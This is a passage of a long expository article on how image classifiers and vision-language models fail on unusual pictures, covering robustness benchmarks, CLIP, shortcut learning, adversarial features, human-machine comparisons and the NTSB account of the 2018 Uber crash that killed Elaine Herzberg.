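The mildest of these tests used pictures that weren't chosen to be strange. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected a new ImageNet test set by the original method, taking photographs from Flickr from around the same years and giving crowd workers the original labeling instructions. The 10,000 new pictures should have been about as hard as the old ones, but every classifier did worse on them, mostly by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best classifier's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

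Chance can't explain a drop that large, because with 10,000 pictures a score is uncertain by only about 1 point. A more worrying possibility was that developers had spent years tuning their classifiers to the old test set. The newest classifiers would then have lost the most, but they tended to lose slightly less than older ones. The scores lay close to a straight line:

$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11 \cdot \text{acc}_{\text{old}} - 20.2\%$$

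A classifier that gets 60% of the old pictures right gets about 46% of the new ones right, and one that gets 80% of the old pictures right gets about 69% of the new ones. A 20-point gain on the old pictures therefore came with a slightly larger gain on the new ones.

The remaining explanation is the pictures themselves. Recht and colleagues got almost exactly the original scores when they used only the easiest pictures they had collected. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the drop to how Recht and colleagues matched the new pictures to the old. They had matched them by the share of workers who accepted a label, which is a noisy measure when there are only a few workers. Some mediocre pictures got high marks by luck, so the new set was a little less clear than it seemed. Correcting for this left only about 3.6 of the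 11.7 points unexplained. Classifiers can evidently lose many points just because the photographs are slightly less clear, even when nothing in them is unusual.

### Household objects in odd places

For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) collected deliberately unusual photographs. They asked crowd workers to photograph objects at home, and told them which room to use, how to turn the object and where to hold the camera, so a chair might lie on its back in a bathroom. The 50,000 pictures cover 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also ImageNet categories. On those 113, classifiers scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet.

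Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) note in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* that a reanalysis by Ali Borji pointed to possible labeling errors in ObjectNet, though a substantial drop in accuracy remained after he allowed for them. ObjectNet still has a big advantage as a measure of how common errors are, because nobody chose its pictures by checking whether a network got them wrong.

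### Pictures chosen because a network failed

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) did choose pictures that way in *Natural Adversarial Examples*. They downloaded a large number of labeled photographs and kept ones that ResNet-50 misclassified. The result, ImageNet-A, has 7,500 pictures in 200 categories. (Despite the paper's title, nobody altered the pixels.)

The photographs in ImageNet-A were chosen because ResNet-50 misclassified them, so other networks' scores are more informative than its own. If two classifiers were each wrong on 10% of photographs and their mistakes were unrelated, the second would be right on 90% of the pictures the first got wrong. DenseNet-121, which has a different design but similar ImageNet accuracy, was right on only about 2% of ImageNet-A. Networks trained on the same photographs therefore seem to share many of their errors. The fact that five classifiers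 mistook a rotated stretcher for a matchstick also suggests this.

But the selection makes ImageNet-A look harder than it is, because some of the difficulty is specific to ResNet-50 and similar networks. Taori and colleagues found that classifiers weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to the 0.5% expected from guessing. Above ResNet-50's level, each extra percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least 8 more on ImageNet-A. Accuracy rose much more slowly on test sets that hadn't been filtered this way.

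A companion set, ImageNet-O, tests classifiers' confidence with 2,000 photographs of things that are not among ImageNet's 1,000 labels but that ResNet-50 labeled with high confidence. Methods for detecting unfamiliar pictures did about as well as chance on it. Later methods do better but still have trouble with categories that resemble ImageNet's.

### Better on strange pictures, or just better?

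A classifier may improve on strange pictures simply because it has improved on all pictures. To separate the two, Taori and colleagues define effective robustness, which is accuracy on the harder pictures beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

Here $\text{acc}_1$ is the accuracy of classifier $f$ on the ordinary test set, and $\text{acc}_2$ is its accuracy on the harder one. The function $\beta$ gives the typical accuracy on the harder set for standard classifiers with the same $\text{acc}_1$.

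The line for the rebuilt ImageNet can serve as an example of $\beta$. (Taori and colleagues fitted their line on a stretched scale, but the idea is the same.) Suppose classifier A scores 75% on the old pictures and 66% on the new ones. The line predicts 63% on the new ones, so A's effective robustness is 3 points. Classifier B scores 85% on the old pictures and the predicted 74% on the new ones, so its effective robustness is about zero. B is more accurate on both sets, but only A has learned something that helps particularly with the harder, new pictures.

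Effective robustness can also mislead when read alone. Networks trained against adversarial examples had an average of 6.7 points of effective robustness on video frames chosen to expose inconsistent labels. But when Taori and colleagues compared ResNet-50s with and without this training, they found that it lowered accuracy on those frames by an average of 8.5 points.

They tested 204 ImageNet classifiers, 86 of which used some method meant to make them more robust. On unaltered photographs, most of these methods did not raise classifiers above the line. Effective robustness on artificially blurred or noisy pictures correlated only weakly (0.24) with effective robustness on the rebuilt ImageNet. More training data helped most consistently, but only modestly. The best of the accurate classifiers trained on extra pictures were about 1 to 2 points above the line, while one trained on 300 million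 pictures was slightly below it.

### CLIP's jump

CLIP changed this a year later. The table compares the largest CLIP model with ResNet-101, an ImageNet classifier with the same accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures. Their results come from the 2021 paper that introduced CLIP. The last column shows a newer, related model from *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025).

| Test pictures | ResNet-101 | CLIP (2021) | Perception Encoder (2025) |
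|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% | 85.4% |
| ImageNet, rebuilt | 64.3% | 70.1% | 80.2% |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% | 88.2% |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.1% | 92.6% |

On the line, a model with 76.2% accuracy on the original ImageNet would score 64.4% on the rebuilt version. ResNet-101 scores almost exactly that, and CLIP scores 5.7 points higher. That difference is about three times the largest gain from extra data in 2020.

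The 74-point gap on ImageNet-A is the largest, but it exaggerates the difference because ResNet-101 is a deeper version of the network whose mistakes were used to choose the pictures. ObjectNet gives a fairer comparison, and CLIP gained 40 points on it. Both sets use fewer labels than the full ImageNet test, which makes them easier in that respect and helps explain why CLIP scored higher on ImageNet-A than on ImageNet. Perception Encoder's training recipe was chosen using test sets like these, so its scores may be somewhat higher than they would be on new unusual pictures.

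CLIP reached these scores without using ImageNet's labeled photographs. When its developers fitted a new final step to those photographs, its ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the harder sets fell slightly. The extra points seem to have come from cues that work mainly on ImageNet.

### Variety, language or familiar pictures

The table cannot show why CLIP was more robust than ResNet-101, because the two models differed in several ways at once. CLIP was trained on more pictures and more varied ones, learned from sentences instead of labels, and used a different loss.

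Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tried to separate the possible causes of CLIP's robustness in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. They recovered the original Flickr text for over 400,000 ImageNet photographs and trained a network on those pairs by CLIP's method. If language were the source of CLIP's robustness, this network should have been robust too, but it was no more robust than ordinary ImageNet classifiers of the same accuracy. They concluded that the variety of the training pictures was the main cause and that the other differences contributed little or nothing.

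A varied web collection of hundreds of millions of pictures may contain near-copies of the test pictures, but these can't be the main explanation for CLIP's accuracy. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* They removed pictures from a large web collection if they were more similar to the test pictures than ImageNet's own training photographs are, then retrained CLIP on the rest. Accuracy fell on some test sets but remained high overall.

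*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, was less favorable to CLIP. They sorted web pictures by style and trained a CLIP model only on natural photographs. It did much worse on drawings and paintings of familiar objects than a CLIP model whose training included such pictures. This is compatible with the earlier result. CLIP can recognize a sketch of a dog without training on a nearly identical one, but a good part of that ability depends on training on sketches. By the same reasoning, to recognize a particular bus on its side, a network probably needs training on many photographs of things on their sides, though it may not need one of that bus.

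### What frequency predicts for rare combinations

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) put numbers on this dependence in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*. They counted how often 4,029 concepts, such as kinds of animal or object, appear in five collections of training pictures, and compared the counts with the accuracy of 34 models. Accuracy rose by roughly equal steps each time the count multiplied:

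$$\text{accuracy}(c) \approx a + b \log_{10} n(c)$$

Here $n(c)$ is the number of training examples of concept $c$, and $b$ is the gain from having ten times as many examples. The pattern held when the researchers controlled for how similar the training and test pictures were. On a new test of 290 rare concepts, models did much worse than expected from their ImageNet scores.

Suppose a model is right 40% of the time on a concept with 100 examples, and that $b$, the gain from each tenfold increase in examples, is 10 points. The model will need 10,000 examples to reach 60% and a million to reach 80%, so the second 20-point gain takes a hundred times as much additional data as the first.

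Suppose a collection of 400 million pictures has 200,000 with sheep, and 1 picture in 200 shows a kitchen. If sheep appeared in kitchens as often as anything else does, 1,000 pictures would show a sheep in a kitchen. If they were a hundred times rarer there, only 10 would. A model that had to learn "sheep in a kitchen" as a separate concept from those 10 pictures would be right about 30% of the time, compared with about 73% for a model that recognized sheep equally well anywhere, because the second model could learn from all 200,000 pictures of sheep.

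Udandarao and colleagues measured single concepts, so their result doesn't decide between these two possibilities. Other evidence suggests that the truth is in between, closer to the better one. In *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, Qu and Xie (2025) made pictures of paired objects and sorted the pairs by how much more or less often than chance their names appeared together in CLIP's training text. Accuracy differed by 14 points between the top and bottom 5% of the pictures. Gairola and colleagues found a similar gap of 5 to 11 points on real photographs. So models can apply much of what they have learned about sheep to a sheep in a kitchen, but not all of it.

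If collections grow tenfold, the 10 pictures of sheep in kitchens become 100 and the model improves. But if only 1 in 1,000 of those pictures shows a sheep dyed orange, the larger collection will probably have none. Each additional oddity makes a picture rarer by some factor, and there are far more possible combinations of oddities than pictures. On this view, more data mostly shifts the errors to pictures with several odd features at once.

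### Where things stand in late 2026

Large models have mostly stopped misidentifying common, clearly visible objects because of an odd room or an odd angle. ObjectNet scores show far fewer of these mistakes than in 2019, and two VLMs from 2024 matched people on rotated objects. However, Bersch and colleagues found that backgrounds still have some effect, even on CLIP.

Small classifiers have improved much less. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained networks on TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with small pictures. The networks scored 1.9% on ImageNet-A, and 2.9% when descriptions of the categories guided the training. Full-size networks had similar scores in 2019. Low resolution makes the test harder for the small networks, but the result fits the view that larger models improved mainly because of larger and more varied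 training data, which a small network trained from scratch doesn't have.

Among large models, the remaining errors tend to involve details. VLMBias and CounterCount found that models good at counting the parts of ordinary things often give the usual number when a picture shows a different one. ORIC found that models also overlook small objects that don't fit the scene. On *HumanSightBench* (November 2026), the best score among eight models was 90% on basic recognition questions but only 27.5% on counting questions. The recognition scores are all multiples of 10, so that part probably has just ten questions, but the counting scores are low for every model.

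People often cite two broader tests as evidence that models still can't see properly, although neither is mainly about odd objects. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) has 388 puzzles that need little language, such as following a line through a tangle or finding the one tile that differs. In January, Gemini 3 Pro had the best score of any model, 49.7%, compared with 94.1% for adults. On a smaller version, it scored about 20 points below six-year-olds.

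That gap closed quickly, at least for models with tools. According to Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* model card, that model, released in July, scored 85.7% when it could write and run Python programs, and one of the models compared with it scored 90.5%. A program can enlarge part of a picture or compare two tiles pixel by pixel, so these scores don't show how much better the models' own vision has become.

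*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell what a scene implies, for example whether a car would fit between two parked ones or why someone stopped running after a bus. It excludes questions that a sharp close-up would answer. People answered 93.1% of the questions correctly. In the paper's October results, GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6%, Claude Opus 5.5 44.6% and Claude Fable 5.1 40.8%. Scale Labs, which runs the leaderboard, has since listed Gemini 4 Argon first with 55.4%, a lead well within the margin of error. These scores predate GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

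Without the pictures and videos, GPT-6 Astra's score fell to 6.6%, so this test can't be passed on the wording of the questions alone, unlike many older visual tests. Guo and colleagues also sorted 8,573 wrong answers by cause. Models had misidentified an object, a person or a person's role in 20% of them and missed a decisive visual cue in 21%, while faulty logic accounted for only about 5%. Misjudging who is in charge in a room is a very different mistake from calling a sheep a cat, but many of the errors still happen before any reasoning starts.

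Models make some of these errors less often when they can examine the picture more closely. On 388 of the tasks, Claude Fable 5.1's score rose from 41.2% to 57.7% when it worked inside Claude Code, a program that lets it inspect and manipulate the files. Across four such pairings of model and program, mistakes about objects and roles fell from 181 to 147. Cases where a model assumed that two things overlapping in the picture were lined up in space hardly changed, from 102 to 101, because enlarging a flat picture adds no information about depth.

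Even on spatial tasks, models are not always far behind people. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, a model draws an apartment's floor plan from about 20 photographs of its rooms. Gemini 4 Carbon has tied the human score of 0.586, where 1 would be perfect. A model can match people at one visual task and be far behind at another that seems no harder, so a high average is a poor guide to how it will handle a particular kind of unusual picture.

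## What the errors show about what was learned

The experiments so far measure how often networks err and which cues mislead them, but researchers still disagree about what the networks have learned. Some conclude that networks have no model of objects, causes and events. Others think the networks learn rules that work on ordinary photographs but fail elsewhere, or that they rely on real features of pictures that people ignore.

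### Patterns without a model of the world

The caption that described a crashing airliner as parked appears in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016). The paper distinguishes recognizing patterns, which means finding features that predict a label, from building a model of what produced the picture. A person with such a model can explain a scene, imagine how it might have gone differently and plan what to do about it.

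The captioner often named the main objects correctly but missed how they were related. Lake and colleagues conclude that it "does not build the right causal model", because a system must represent the forces, intentions and causes involved in an unfamiliar event to describe it correctly.

Some of the same researchers had built a program with a causal model for a much simpler task, recognizing handwritten characters, which it represented as series of pen strokes. After one example of an unfamiliar character, the program recognized further examples about as well as people did, and better than the convolutional networks of the time. Handwriting suits this approach because researchers know roughly how people produce letters and could build that process into the program, whereas nobody has a comparable model of everything that can happen in a photograph.

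Marcus gives an even simpler example from experiments he ran in 1997, in which he trained small networks to output the same number they received, in binary. Networks trained only on even numbers could copy some new even numbers but failed on all the odd ones. Given 15 (1111), for example, a network returned 14 (1110). Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so no training example required a 1 in the last place. "Copy every digit" and "copy every digit but the last, then write 0" fit the training examples equally well. Marcus concludes that such networks can interpolate between training examples but can't extrapolate beyond them, and he thinks larger modern networks have the same basic weakness.

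François Chollet, who created the Keras neural network software, argued in a 2017 post on The Keras Blog that a deep network is a chain of smooth geometric transformations and works only where training examples densely cover the possible inputs. People, by contrast, can combine familiar concepts to imagine something they have never seen, such as a horse wearing jeans. Chollet predicted that no amount of data would be enough to train a deep network to write software from a product description.

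That prediction was wrong. AI systems built on deep networks now write most of the code at the leading AI companies. These systems also write out intermediate steps and run programs to check their work, which a single pass through a network can't do, but deep networks produce those steps too. So smooth transformations don't by themselves prevent deep networks from programming.

The progress on odd photographs is weaker evidence against Lake and colleagues. Networks trained on larger and more varied sets of pictures became much better at recognizing objects in odd positions, without anyone adding an explicit model of the world. But they may have learned something like such a model from the pictures, or they may have learned patterns that cover more cases. Lake and colleagues thought future networks might acquire some of these abilities, and Marcus already considered deep learning a valuable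 tool for classifying pictures when data are plentiful. A better test of their argument is whether models can tell what is going on in a scene. Humanity's Sixth Sense tests this, and even the best models of late 2026 did far worse on it than people.

### Rules that work until the pictures change

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trace many failures to a single problem, in which a network learns a rule that succeeds on the usual tests but is not the one its developers intended. As a demonstration, they trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to the level of guessing when location no longer predicted the answer, because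 it had learned to rely on location instead of shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the training pictures, because the moons were smaller.

No number of extra test pictures of the same kind could have revealed this. Let $f$ be the intended rule, $g$ a shortcut, and $P$ the distribution that both the training and test pictures come from. A picture can contribute to the difference in accuracy only if the two rules give different answers, so

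$$|\text{acc}_P(f) - \text{acc}_P(g)| \le P\big(f(x) \ne g(x)\big)$$

For the stars and moons, the right side is zero, so the two rules get the same score. Suppose instead that $f$ recognizes sheep anywhere, $g$ only outdoors, and 1 sheep photograph in 1,000 was taken indoors. Their scores on sheep photographs will differ by about 0.1 percentage points, whether the test has ten thousand pictures or a million. If half the sheep were indoors, the scores would differ by 50 points, but a developer has to suspect that the background matters before making such a test.

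People and animals also take shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to distinguish the colors of a maze's walls but were smelling the paint, though the story came from a colleague, not a published experiment. Similarly, a student who memorizes a textbook can do well on a multiple-choice exam without understanding the subject.

Much of the evidence about unusual pictures fits this account. If a network relies on a shortcut, its errors should follow the misleading cue rather than occur at random. In CounterCount, most wrong answers on altered pictures gave the usual number. Breaking the link between cue and label in training should also reduce the errors, as it did when Xiao and colleagues put training objects on random backgrounds.

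However, researchers can easily call any failure a shortcut after the fact. To show that a model relies on a cue, they need to name the cue first and then change only that cue. The effect of background meets this standard, but when a VLM overlooks a small object in an unexpected scene, the object may cover too few pixels. Geirhos and colleagues also recommend tests on which most current models struggle. These tests are good at finding weaknesses but, like ImageNet-A, can make them look more common than they are.

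Whether a rule counts as a shortcut also depends on what people intended, as Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge. Nothing in the training pictures indicated that shape mattered and location didn't, just as nothing in Marcus's examples indicated what to do with a final 1. People bring assumptions that favor one rule over the other. Which rule a network learns depends on its architecture, training data, loss and learning procedure, and developers can change all four. A convolutional network, for example, could not have used location in this way. If the problem is a wrong rule, developers may be able to fix it without the different kind of system that Marcus calls for.

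### Useful features that people ignore

A network may also use a cue that predicts the label but that people don't perceive. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that this happens with adversarial examples, which are pictures that an attacker has altered slightly to fool a network. Their argument is also relevant to natural errors, because it suggests that a network can disagree with people and still have learned something real.

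They define a feature as any number $f(x)$ that a program can compute from a picture $x$, shifted so that its average is zero. Let the label $y$ be +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat. A feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label, and robust if this remains true after an attacker makes the worst possible small change $\delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] > 0 \ \text{ (useful)} \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\big] > 0 \ \text{ (robust)}$$

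Suppose that $y f(x)$, the label times the feature's value, averages 0.8 for the shape of the ears and 0.4 for a faint pixel pattern. Both features are useful because their averages are positive. A small change to the image can lower the ears' average by only 0.2 but the pixel pattern's by 1, so only the ears' average stays positive, which makes the ears the only robust feature. Ordinary training distinguishes between the two only by how well they predict the label.

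To find out whether real pictures contain such faint but useful patterns, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training picture slightly so that an ordinary network gave it a chosen label, usually a wrong one. They then made that the picture's official label. A person might see an ordinary dog with the label "cat". They trained new networks on these pictures and tested them on unaltered, correctly labeled ones. The table shows their accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, and on a simplified version of ImageNet:

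| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered toward a random label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered toward a label fixed by the original category | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the last row, every dog might be labeled "cat". A network that learned only from what people can see would then call ordinary dogs cats and get nearly everything wrong. The trained network was right 43.7% of the time on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%. The faint patterns must therefore carry information that also holds for new pictures.

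It is less clear whether the faint patterns are real features of dogs and cats. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposes a stricter test. If the patterns are as useful as natural features, a network should also be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) offers a rival explanation, superposition, in which a network stores more features than it can keep separate, so they interfere with one another.

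*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) connects the issue to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who defined "grue" as green before a certain time and blue after it. Every emerald examined before that time fits both "green" and "grue", so we can't tell from the observations alone which to expect in the future. The stars and moons pose the same problem, because either shape or location would sort the training pictures correctly. People find "green" more natural, perhaps because evolution shaped their perception, but other regularities may suit a network just as well.

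Buckner also warns against assuming that every useful pattern is real. A lens flare in a photograph helps show where the light was, but its appearance depends partly on the lens. He calls such patterns artifacts and suggests that one way to identify them is to check whether changing the pattern ever changes the thing it predicts. If it never does, the pattern may be an artifact. A similar test helps with backgrounds. Removing the grass does not turn a cow into another animal, so grass is a real and useful part of many cow photographs but not part of what makes the animal a cow.

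The hidden-features explanation fits a few cases, such as the rotated jellyfish, whose fine markings helped networks more than people. It explains little about the sheep or the dog, because people can easily see a kitchen or a fifth leg but give these things a different weight than the networks do.

### Fair comparisons with people

Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that strange behavior may not reveal much about what a system knows. He distinguishes competence, the underlying knowledge, from performance, what the system does under particular conditions. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they look longer when an object in a puppet show floats in the air. They may drop toys because they can't control their hands well.

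To make comparisons fairer, Firestone suggests giving machines human limits, giving people machine limits, or adapting the task to each. Zhou and Firestone, for example, showed people meaningless patterns that networks label with high confidence and had them choose from a few of the network's labels. People picked the network's answer more often than chance, though someone describing such a pattern freely would hardly call it a crossword puzzle. This makes the network's answer less bizarre, although choosing among a few labels is much easier than choosing among 1,000. A captioner that has no word for "ferret" must likewise choose from the words it has when it names one.

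The tests with rotated objects showed that viewing time also matters. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns that critics often measure machines against an inflated idea of human ability. CounterCount's human scores somewhat overstate that ability because they come from majority votes.

Some differences between people and networks remain after such adjustments. Firestone's main example is an experiment in which Kim, Ricci and Serre trained nine convolutional networks to judge whether two abstract shapes were the same. All nine scored at or near chance, although they easily learned to judge whether two shapes touched or one enclosed the other. People find the same-or-different task trivial, and limits on eyesight or answer options can't explain the gap. The researchers saw the failure as a fundamental weakness of feedforward networks, in which information flows only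 from the picture toward the answer.

However, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) found in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* that feedback may not be necessary for visual reasoning tasks like these. So even when a careful comparison finds a failure, that failure can be specific to the networks tested.

### Networks as models of human vision

Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) reach a much harsher conclusion than Firestone in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*. Many researchers consider deep networks the best models of human object recognition because they classify pictures accurately and best predict people's errors and brain activity. Bowers and colleagues object that these tests average over pictures that differ in many ways, so they don't show which features make the networks match people.

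Suppose a brain area responds to shape and a network responds to texture. An elephant in an ordinary photograph has both an elephant's shape and an elephant's skin, so the network could predict the brain area's activity very well. Researchers therefore face the stars-and-moons problem too. If they compare people and networks only on ordinary pictures, they can't tell whether the two use the same features.

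Bowers and colleagues want experiments that change one thing at a time. They report that in almost all such comparisons, networks differ greatly from people, and that networks account for almost none of the findings of psychological research on vision. Their approach is compatible with Firestone's rules for fair comparison. Firestone asks critics to rule out superficial causes of a difference between people and networks, and Bowers and colleagues ask the same of enthusiasts who see a similarity.

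In a reply, Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023) agree that some claims about deep networks are exaggerated. But they also reject pessimism, because networks improve quickly and "today's limitations are often tomorrow's successes". They want models both to predict and to explain. Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, are less optimistic that progress alone will fix the problems. They find that networks' strategies are becoming less like people's as the networks grow larger and more accurate, and they recommend better training data and learning algorithms.

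The tests on unusual pictures give some support to both replies. The best networks did nearly as well as people on the visual anagrams, while ResNet-50 did badly. But accuracy on ordinary pictures didn't guarantee a good score on the anagrams, since two transformers with similar ImageNet scores did very differently on them.

A network's design, as well as its training data, can affect what it learns. The Santa Fe Institute's *Do deep learning models recognize 3D shapes* (2026) describes how Shuhao Fu and colleagues tested people and two networks on objects made of scattered points, called point clouds. People still did well when there were few points or the local surface was distorted, but did much worse when the parts were scrambled. The Point Transformer behaved more like people than DGCNN, a convolutional network, did. The researchers traced this difference to a component that summarizes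 the shape more abstractly at each layer. Removing it made the Point Transformer behave less like people, and adding it to DGCNN made that network behave more like them. This is close to the kind of controlled experiment that Bowers and colleagues want, although point clouds are much simpler than photographs.

### When the evidence is there but goes unused

The 2026 experiments with counterfactual images are evidence against the simplest explanation for many miscounts, that the models can't see the odd detail. Gemma-4 31B counted legs more accurately after researchers blocked the picture tokens that identified the animal, even though this added no information. That result is stronger evidence than finding the leg count in the encoder's output with a probe. A powerful enough probe could also find the count in the raw pixels, whereas blocking the tokens changed the model's own answers.

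These results only partly fit Firestone's distinction between competence and performance. A baby's weak control of its hands is separate from what it knows about gravity, but a VLM's tendency to give the usual number is part of what it learned, not just a superficial limit on performance. The model seems to have learned both to count and to recall the usual number, but not when to do each.

Relying on statistics isn't necessarily a mistake, even if some critics would say these errors are what to expect from a system that only approximates statistics. The sheep-or-cat calculation showed why, and people also rely on context when they get only a glance at a picture.

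The useful question is how well a learned rule works when the usual patterns no longer hold. Complete failure on every new combination would suggest that models lack something people have, while smaller losses suggest a difference of degree. Marcus's copying networks failed on every odd number, but recent models lost only a little accuracy when real photographs showed unusual combinations of objects. The models in CounterCount lost much more on altered pictures but still got about half of them right. "Statistical approximation" could describe all of these systems, so we can't use the phrase to predict how badly any of them will do on an unusual picture.

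### What one absurd answer can prove

One absurd caption shows that a system can make such mistakes, but it is much weaker evidence about how often the system fails or what it has learned. Suppose system A gives absurd answers to 2% of pictures and system B to 20%. If an unknown system, either A or B, gives an absurd answer to one randomly chosen picture, this favors B by 10 to 1. But people didn't pick the famous captions at random, so those captions don't support this kind of inference.

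Marcus is probably right that no healthy person would mistake a parking sign for a refrigerator. His example shows that the captioner can make mistakes people wouldn't, but it doesn't show that the captioner usually works differently from people, because it compares one of the captioner's worst answers with what people normally do.

A single good caption also proves little. Zitnick and colleagues discuss a correct machine-written caption about a giraffe standing on grass next to a tree. The training set contained many similar scenes, and a caption copied from one of them could have fit just as well, so the correct caption doesn't show that the captioner recognized the animal, what it was doing and where it was.

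Comparing a network's answers to a matched pair of pictures, such as the same sheep in a meadow and in a kitchen, is more informative than looking at a single answer, because it can show that the background caused the error. Even then, the network may have learned a lot about sheep but given too much weight to the kitchen.

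## Where the errors do harm

A misread picture hurts someone only if a person or machine acts on the mistake, as when a car fails to brake, a police officer draws a gun, or a blind reader believes a false caption. In several of the best-known cases, the picture was fairly ordinary.

### A woman walking a bicycle

On the night of March 18, 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat, but the system was in control. This account follows *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), in which the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data.

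The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away. It combined cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and labeled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". Nearly all its labels for Herzberg came from lidar, so this was not purely a misread photograph, but the system still had to choose one label from a short list.

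The label determined how the system predicted movement. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, and it treated "other" objects as stationary. It had no default path for pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it could predict a crossing from a pedestrian's observed movement as long as the label stayed the same. When an object's label changed, the system stopped using the object's earlier positions.

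Those positions are essential for predicting a crossing. If $x(t)$ is how far across the road someone is at time $t$, a program needs two positions, taken $\Delta$ seconds apart, to estimate her speed $v$ and where she will be $\tau$ seconds later:

$$v = \frac{x(t) - x(t-\Delta)}{\Delta} \qquad x(t+\tau) \approx x(t) + v\tau$$

Someone walking at 4.5 feet per second covers 2.25 feet in half a second. From her positions at the start and end of that half second, a program can predict that she will be 18 feet farther across in four seconds, about one and a half lanes. Without the earlier position, it can't calculate her velocity and can only guess from the label.

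| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between that lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
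| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system planned to steer around her 1.5 seconds before impact, but 0.3 seconds later it was too late to do so. It then delayed braking for one second, which Uber had programmed it to do because of concerns about false alarms. By then, braking within the system's limits could no longer prevent the collision, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. It sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. The car was traveling at 39 mph just before it hit her.

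The system could have avoided the crash without using the label "pedestrian". An unknown object moving steadily toward the car's lane is reason enough to slow down. Stopping from 45 mph takes roughly 140 feet under the system's own braking limits, and the car was still 243 feet away 3.9 seconds before impact.

A person pushing a bicycle across a dark road is less common than a pedestrian at a crosswalk or a cyclist in a lane, which may be why the label kept changing. But the NTSB attributes the failure to classify her as a pedestrian to the system's design, which didn't account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Both that omission and the rule about earlier positions were design choices.

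The NTSB concluded that the operator's failure to watch the road probably caused the crash. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down for five of the last six seconds before the crash. An attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, the pedestrian's crossing while impaired, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

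Uber's system also switched off the Volvo's factory-installed emergency braking. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, so they are probably optimistic. Still, the factory brakes in them came on 1.4 seconds before impact, hardly earlier than Uber's system recognized the emergency, so hard braking might have saved her even with recognition that late.

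Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes. According to Fortune (2019), the company told the NTSB that the new version would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before impact.

Recognition errors are just as hard to separate from bad decisions in some newer cases. In May 2025, Waymo recalled the software of about 1,200 robotaxis after low-speed collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. A detector could easily miss a thin chain across a driveway, but a car could also detect the chain and misjudge its own path. Waymo issued another recall that December because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. A car can recognize a school bus and still break the rule about stopping for it.

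### A bag of chips

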